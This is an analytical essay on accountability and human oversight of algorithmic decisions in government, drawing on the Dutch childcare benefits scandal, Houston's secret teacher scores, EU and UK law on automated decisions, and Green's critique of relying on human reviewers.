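One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But managers had ignored weeks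 of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had built a control room that gave operators the wrong information.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), whom Hartzog and Silbey quote as opponents, give a third account in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly treat a machine as able to bear it. Penalties work on officials because officials care about their jobs, freedom and standing. They do not work this way on software, because its operators can delete its memory or change how it responds to incentives. An agency that says "the system decided" is therefore assigning the decision to something that nobody can hold to account.

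The three accounts imply different remedies. An agency with a many-hands problem needs records of who chose what. An agency that uses its caseworkers as a moral crumple zone has to assign blame according to how much control each person had, and keeping more records might make the problem worse if they show only the caseworker's click. An agency with an ethics sink has to name a person who answers for the software's results.

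### Three conditions for using AI

Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks are a result of design decisions, not an inevitable effect of AI. Cooper and colleagues similarly attribute the four barriers to how organisations make and use software. Both accounts conflict with Hartzog and Silbey's claim that the harm is built into AI.

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for legitimate use of AI. The first is that an agency keeps clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The people held accountable need real discretion as well as a personal stake in the outcome. A caseworker in a moral crumple zone can lose her job over a decision in which she had no real choice.

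Staff must also be able to verify that the system works correctly. Schmitz and Bryson don't think this requires understanding how the model works internally. If software highlights where two documents conflict, an official can check the result by reading both.

The last condition is that AI must not damage either of a bureaucracy's two purposes, legitimacy and stewardship. Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the laws of elected representatives. Stewardship is the long-term stability that a public service gives the country. It depends partly on having officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction. An agency that replaces them with one system may have nobody to object as Colleen Taylor did to Robodebt.

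The second condition is harder to meet for a risk score than for a comparison of documents. An officer can't verify a score by reading the file, because the score predicts something that has not happened yet or that nobody has investigated. To test the scores, the agency would need results from many earlier cases, including a random sample of people with low scores. No individual officer can collect these, so managers have to share the duty to verify.

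### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims money they were not entitled to. For years, the tax administration's benefits office treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters over small mistakes. The lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, investigated the causes in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

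Much of the damage came from a rule called the all-or-nothing approach. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the costs could lose the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and the parent could prove only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share. She would have to repay the full €8,000. Under a proportionate rule, because she had accounted for 98 per cent of the costs, she would keep 98 per cent of the allowance and repay €160.

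The benefits office hired Deloitte, a consultancy, to design a self-learning risk classification model that would pick out applications with a higher risk of error or fraud, and used it to choose which ones to check closely. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were defrauding the benefits system. Four days later, senior officials decided to speed up work on the model. Staff developed, tested and began using it over the weekend of the king's investiture, from 27 to 30 April.

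Nobody wrote a functional design for the model or assessed its effect on people's privacy. Deloitte assumed that the privacy assessment was the benefits office's job, and the office did not do one. This is a small example of the problem of many hands, since each organisation could say the other was responsible.

Experienced staff chose the indicators that weekend, so the model reflected their professional judgement. But nobody tested statistically whether the indicators predicted errors. The childcare indicators included income, being single and the age of a person's citizen service number, which can reveal when an immigrant arrived. The rent allowance indicators included whether the rent was divisible by ten. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score for both benefits, although neither requires it.

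A separate selection method, called "high allowance/high risk", had a similar effect. Figures the benefits office gave an advisory committee in 2019 show how much the people at the top of that selection differed from everyone else.

| | Highest-risk group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| Not a Dutch national | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |

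Some of this difference is innocent, because people with low incomes receive the highest allowances, but the government conceded it could not rule out bias. The Tweede Kamer inquiry also found that the risk model reinforced its own results. If officials mainly check single parents, they will find most of their errors among single parents, and a model that learns from those checks will give single parents higher risk scores. Random checks on other applicants could have exposed this.

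Officials manually checked applications with high scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they got no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official examining a parent's receipts therefore could not tell her why her application had been selected. In 2016, Deloitte noted that staff at the benefits office did not know what the risk scores meant, even as the office was using them more widely.

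Nobody can now give the parents that explanation either. The finance ministry gave the inquiry scorecards, some software and two training databases, but the model itself, its inputs and the results of its runs were missing, so the inquiry could not reconstruct how the model had worked. It had to tell parents who had asked "Why me?" that it could not say exactly why officials had treated them in particular so harshly.

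### Who contributed, and who paid

The model selected whom to investigate, but the rule that ruined people did not come from it. The inquiry blamed all three branches of the state. Cabinets proposed badly designed laws and parliament passed them. These laws made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information, and the distinction between fraud and an honest mistake disappeared. Members of parliament and journalists also pressed for a tougher policy.

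Budgets made this worse, because the benefits office had agreed to recover €25 million a year by fighting fraud. When it looked likely to miss the target, it put 2,000 more people it suspected of fraud through intensive checks. It took the staff from the department that handled objections and appeals, so parents had to wait longer for a reply. The office was producing more decisions for people to challenge while weakening the process in which it had to explain them.

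Managers and caseworkers also acted on poor information. The tax administration kept a separate register of fraud suspicions, and the benefits office stopped people's allowances based on these suspicions without routinely verifying them.

The courts should have corrected these decisions. The country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, then rejected it under the same law. The inquiry concluded that the law had always allowed a milder reading, and criticised the court for still not admitting, in 2024, that its earlier rulings were wrong. A judge could have stopped the all-or-nothing approach without knowing anything about the risk model.

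The consequences for those responsible were mostly collective. In January 2021, the Dutch cabinet called the affair a "black page" in the history of the Dutch government and expressed deep shame. It resigned the same day, two months before a scheduled election, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, later formed another government. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful data processing, including the use of nationality in the model, but one part of the state paid that fine to another.

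The inquiry focused more on why the scandal had happened than on who was to blame. Its members insisted that the events resulted from choices by individuals, including some who looked away. Even so, after years of investigation, it was still hard to assign responsibility because so many people had been involved. The government was also slow to respond. The Dutch cabinet in office when the inquiry reported in February 2024 left the substantive reply to its successor, which sent it that December.

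Parents were the first to face the consequences. They had to repay the money and live with being labelled fraudsters, much as Elish's operators take the blame for a plant they didn't design. In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and many waited years for a decision on their full losses.

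### A secret score in Houston

Poor design and missing records left the Dutch officials without an explanation, while Houston's school district lacked one because its supplier kept the method secret. The district used EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A low score could contribute to a teacher losing her job.

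SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores it received. The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court noted that a mistake in the data or code could produce a wrong score, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find the mistake. The teachers' expert got limited access to the software but could not reproduce the scores.

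Mistakes were also hard to correct. The model compared teachers with one another, and the district said that changing one teacher's data would therefore mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's score. A head teacher who agreed that a score was wrong could do little about it.

The court let the teachers' claim about fair procedure go to trial but dismissed their other constitutional claims. It did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets; if secret scores were incompatible with fair procedure, the remedy was for the district to stop basing such decisions on them. The parties settled in October 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of these scores as long as nobody could verify them.

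The ruling puts the duty to explain on the public employer, which chose to buy a product it could not explain. A company may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but an agency can refuse to buy on those terms. Schmitz and Bryson similarly say that agencies have to specify and procure oversight like any other feature.

### What public registers reveal

A claimant can hardly question a system she doesn't know about, so some governments publish lists of the AI they use. Canada released its first government-wide register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the country's more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

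About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, and only a small share served the public or a mixed audience. Systems used by employees can still harm the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search system helps officers flag travellers and goods as high-risk, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller could learn from it that the software exists, but not whether a match forces an officer to question her.

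Roughly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many described faster work and smaller backlogs, but few explained how the agency trains its staff to recognise mistakes. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes the systems visible but does not give people a way to contest decisions.

Canadian agencies have had to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems since 2019 and publish the results. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments in the register, though they don't give a number. They also cite a separate register of 303 automated government tools, compiled at Western University, in which 4 per cent had a public assessment. A missing assessment doesn't necessarily mean that an agency broke the rule, because the duty covers systems that help make decisions about people and may not apply to a program that translates emails.

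The register can also miss important systems. It has no entry named Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, although the tool may appear under another name. Das and colleagues studied only what departments wrote, so they can't say how staff use the systems. A department might have careful review procedures that it never described. But someone who wants to challenge a decision has to begin with what the department made public.

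### Is software easier to hold to account than a person?

Masley's blog post *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* argues, contrary to the usual worry, that software is easier to hold accountable than people. Critics can identify problems in a large company's software more easily than in the behaviour of scattered individuals, and they can put pressure on the company, whose engineers can reprogram the product. The argument works better for a famous chatbot than for a benefits system, because claimants can't take their business elsewhere and may never learn the supplier's name. But its central point, that a program is easier to correct than people are, applies to public bodies too.

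Auditors can also test software in ways that they can't test a person. An auditor with the Dutch model could take a thousand applications, change only the nationality field and run them again. If the average score fell from 0.62 to 0.48, the auditor would know that the model had added an average of 0.14 for nationality. An official can't forget an applicant's nationality and decide again. He may sincerely deny that it influenced him, and there is no log of his thoughts to check. An official may also hide the real reason for a decision. The Dutch grants official who decided that students with cars could pay for their own education, for example, might have given a more respectable reason if anyone had asked.

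The auditor would have to do more than change the nationality field, because the age of the citizen service number also indicates whether someone is an immigrant. A model without the nationality field could therefore still treat immigrants more harshly. To detect this, the auditor would need to compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing which applications really contained mistakes.

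None of this is possible unless the agency kept the version of the model in use on the day, the data that went into it, the score that came out, and a note of what the official saw and did. Allegheny County had kept enough for De-Arteaga and colleagues to recalculate its faulty scores. Even a parliamentary inquiry with legal powers to demand documents could not make up for the records the Dutch ministry had failed to keep.

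Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems don't necessarily keep such records. They also think the belief that AI is unaccountable can be self-fulfilling. A manager who assumes that no AI can be transparent may not ask for records when she buys a system, and the supplier has little reason to volunteer them.

People outside the agency also need access, and somebody has to act on what they find. The Houston teachers' expert saw some of the software but too little to check a score. A Deloitte manager told the Dutch inquiry that his firm had warned the benefits office about using a model without enough training, yet the office kept using it. An audit can show that a threshold is too low or that a field should be removed, but the agency still has to give someone the authority to make the change, and that person has to expect questions if she doesn't.

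Even complete logs can leave out the part of a decision that matters most to the claimant. They might record that the officer opened the file at 10.02 and confirmed the recommendation at 10.06, but the tribunal would still have to ask her whether she had read the note about the hospital.

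## Does requiring a human reviewer protect professional judgement?

Lawmakers often respond to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. This can protect an officer's judgement if she has time to read what a claimant has written and the power to act on it. But it can also reduce her job to confirming the software's decisions so that the agency complies with the law. Some laws require only that a person be involved, while others try to specify what that person must be able to do.

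### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to public bodies, because a parliament can use it to let an agency automate these decisions.

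The word "solely" leaves a gap. If an officer clicks to confirm that a claimant's payments should stop, the agency can argue that a person made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her credit score was but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The lenders generally could not explain the scores, because they did not have that information either. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

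The ruling could help claimants whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score, especially one that another organisation calculates. But the court did not define "strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling relied on a factual finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low. A claimant would need similar evidence about her agency, and few agencies publish it. Call workers in Allegheny County overrode about a third of their tool's "mandatory" labels, so a European court might not treat such a score as the decision itself.

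The Digital Services Act has a similar rule for online platforms. Article 20(6) requires them to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This protection applies only after the platform has acted and the user has complained. "Supervision" also may not require a person to read every complaint.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The online guide *Human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

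An officer who knows about automation bias may still have only four minutes to review each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how difficult it is even to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Regulators have some time to work this out, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

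### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK, and Canada's wider rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with full effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so an officer's click alone does not exempt a decision from the rules. But the Act also allows more automation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Agencies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

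The older restrictions mostly survive only for sensitive "special category" data, such as health records. The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected to this. In the case of the claimant with the late form, a program that takes account of her hospital stay uses health data, so the agency needs her explicit consent or a specific legal justification. The stricter rule does not apply if the program only compares two dates, so the agency may find it legally simpler to automate the version of the decision that leaves out her explanation.

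The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but it requires anyone assessing it to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify which cases count, with Parliament's approval. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because a decision is not entirely automated if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if they never used that opportunity.

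The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, in recruitment, a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that review should be timely and competent.

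Many organisations do not yet meet these standards. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

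Canada avoids the problem with "solely" because its federal rules cover systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Adding an officer therefore does not exempt a department from the impact assessment required by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

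Systems with a greater impact need more human involvement, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. But its instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know an answer. On a question about risk, this could make a poorly understood system look safer than it is. The Government of Canada strengthened the rules on testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

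### Does a decision need a mental process?

These laws apply on the basis that an agency has made a decision, and they address how much a person contributed to it. An Australian court had to consider whether there had been a decision at all when an official sent a letter he had not read.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned Joseph Pintarich, who owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. He had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some information into a template for bulk letters. According to the resulting letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. A bank that had seen the letter lent him money, and he paid on time. The tax office later said that he still owed most of the interest.

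All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not record a decision.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that agencies could disown an apparent decision by saying their officials had meant something else. He also thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. Kerr doubted the majority's view that such situations would be rare. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on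 Pintarich*.

In this case, the rule that decisions require thought protected the agency from the consequences of its official's failure to read the letter, rather than protecting professional judgement. The ruling does not make every automated decision invalid. The majority accepted that their general description might not fit every legal question, and some Australian laws expressly treat a computer's decision as the agency's own. But a legislature that requires human thought also needs to specify what happens to the citizen when there was none.

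### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies fail even when agencies follow them. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found that none of those seven clearly defined "meaningful", but they generally expected reviewers to be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

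Green first objects that people usually can't do what these policies expect. Reviewers with the power to override often use it badly, as many American judges have done with risk scores. Explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

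He thinks the problem is partly built into the task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the reviewer can't see how the algorithm produced it.

Green also objects that the reviewer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, so the court needs to know whether it is good enough.

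The reviewer can also take the blame for the system's failures, a role Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives could have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers were responsible for deploying such an unreliable system.

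### How far the objections reach

Later evidence suggests that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. The Colorado child protection trial suggests that workers can use a score well, and the Wisconsin bail judge avoided some of the score's needless harshness. Green himself mentions that call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. But workers in both child protection agencies had information beyond the score, and not every reviewer does.

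Green could reply that the Colorado case supports his position, because researchers there tested how workers used the score before anyone claimed it helped. The results do not show that a reviewer in another agency would do equally well.

Besides catching errors, a reviewer can hear the claimant's explanation and give her a chance to object, which Article 22 and the new UK law both treat as a right. Green accepts that ambiguous standards need human discretion, but he opposes using a reviewer as the main safeguard. He adds that the right to ask for a person after an automated decision puts the burden on the claimant. Many people don't know about the right, and those who use it may already have missed a rent payment.

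His argument about legitimacy is that even perfect reviewers could do harm, because they would make it easier to justify systems that expand surveillance or violate rights. This makes sense if the objection to facial recognition is that police should not be tracking people at all, but it makes less sense for a program that checks late forms. If reviewers reliably catch that program's mistakes, the agency has good reason to say the public can trust it.

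### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use should be banned outright. If not, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Counting the days between a deadline and a form's arrival needs almost no discretion, so tested software can do it. Deciding what counts as good cause needs a lot, so Green would leave that to people by default and add an algorithm only if rigorous research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

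If people and software would work together, the agency would have to show that the combination works. Researchers would first test the system with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with trained staff in a laboratory. If the results were good, the agency would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

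Requiring an agency to show in advance that its staff can verify a system goes further than Schmitz and Bryson's condition, which is that staff must be able to verify it. The requirement also makes the people who buy the system accountable.

A laboratory test may still be misleading. Officers in an experiment don't have a queue of claimants or a manager who blames them for overrides, so they may review more carefully than they would at work. A limited field trial like Colorado's would be more convincing, although it exposes some real people to the system before the results are known. Small councils may not be able to afford either kind of test, but a national body could test products that many of them use.

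Approval by elected politicians is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Dutch parliament passed the laws behind the childcare benefits scandal, and Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. Publishing the evidence, which Green also wants, might be a stronger safeguard, because outsiders could check it before the vote.

### Measures that might improve review

Asking an officer to record her own view before she sees the recommendation has the best experimental support of the measures an agency might adopt. Green cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by himself and Yiling Chen in which steps like this improved people's decisions with algorithms. The officer has to read the file to form a view, and the agency can later see how often the recommendation changed her mind. The Colorado teams similarly heard the new allegation before looking at the score.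 But the trial did not vary the order, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from hearing the allegation first. Recording a view also takes time, and an officer who has committed herself in writing might be too slow to accept a good recommendation.

Agencies often require written reasons only for overrides, a practice Green lists among those that researchers still need to evaluate. Asking for equally detailed reasons for agreement would at least remove the extra work of disagreeing. In the earlier model of an officer's choice, both options would then require the same amount of writing, so she would need less certainty before overriding. No experiment discussed here tested this prediction, and hurried officers might paste the same sentence into every file.

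Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases gives staff a chance to find what the software misses, a check the Dutch benefits office needed. The sample has to be large enough to be informative, because if officers check 300 unflagged claims and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 200 mistakes in 20,000 claims. The statistical case for sampling is strong, but nobody has tested whether it also preserves officers' judgement in practice.

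An agency can also plant known errors among the recommendations and see which reviewers notice them. The faulty scores in Allegheny County created this test by accident, and workers' responses to them showed far more about how well they reviewed than an ordinary override rate could. This is good field evidence that agencies can use wrong recommendations to measure the quality of review, but it doesn't show that planting them makes staff more careful. The agency would need to intercept each planted error before it affected a real claimant. It should also tell staff that such tests happen, or they may reasonably see them as traps.

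Limiting caseloads should help if officers confirm recommendations because they have no time to check them. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure may increase over-reliance, but neither the Colorado nor the Wisconsin trial varied caseloads. An officer with seven hours a day can review 105 cases at four minutes each, or 35 at twelve minutes. An agency that can't triple its staff could give a third of the cases a proper review and openly treat the rest as automated, with the safeguards the law then requires. That might protect claimants better than hurriedly checking every case.

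Staff may also need the power to correct the system itself. Overriding a recurring mistake helps the claimants in those cases, but the next claimant is still exposed to it. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for stopping a system, but a caseworker is unlikely to halt a national benefits program on her own authority. A more realistic rule might suspend one type of recommendation after several officers report the same fault, until a named manager responds. Snow's interviews with child welfare practitioners hint that people use a tool more thoughtfully when they can suggest changes to it, but the interviews can't show cause and effect. None of the trials discussed here tested a power to stop the system.

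### A check on 1,000 decisions

None of the laws sets a minimum standard for meaningful review, but an agency can measure whether its reviewers make a difference. Suppose a benefits office randomly selects 1,000 recent cases in which the software recommended stopping a payment and an officer made the decision. The logs record whether the officer opened the claimant's evidence. Two experienced staff members separately decide each case again from the full file, without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision. The office replaces any case on which they can't agree. The results might look like this.

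| What the officer did | Recommendation was wrong | Recommendation was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the evidence and overrode | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| Opened the evidence and confirmed | 16 | 609 | 625 |
| Confirmed without opening the evidence | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The officers corrected 54 per cent of the wrong recommendations and overturned about 2 per cent of the right ones. They left 46 errors in place and added 21, so 67 decisions were wrong, whereas 100 would have been wrong if the software had decided alone. Their review was useful, but the 300 cases at the bottom of the table had no meaningful review, even if the agency describes them as reviewed.

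The table also shows that officers caught 54 of 70 wrong recommendations (77 per cent) when they opened the evidence, and none of the other 30 when they did not. The software was wrong in 10 per cent of both the opened and the unopened cases, so officers were not picking out the doubtful cases to open. More training in spotting errors would do little for a claimant whose file stays closed. If officers opened every file and judged the extra ones as well as those they already open, about 53 decisions would be wrong instead of 67.

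Deciding every file a second time would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a file, or 500 hours if two people each did it. A quicker check would cover all 75 overrides and a random 200 of the 925 confirmations. In this example, the 200 would contain about ten errors, which scales up to about 46 among all the confirmations. But with a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 83.

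For each override, the office should also check whether the officer acted before the payment stopped, because a correct override helps the claimant less if she has already missed her rent. The office should then look for errors with a common cause. If 20 of the 46 uncorrected mistakes involve hospital stays, someone has to change the rule or add a field to the form.

The officers in this example confirmed 92.5 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations. Even perfect reviewers would have confirmed 90 per cent, because 900 of the recommendations were right. A court applying the SCHUFA ruling might still conclude from the officers' confirmation rate that the software had determined nearly every outcome. To judge the review fairly, the court would need to know what the officers did with the 100 wrong recommendations.
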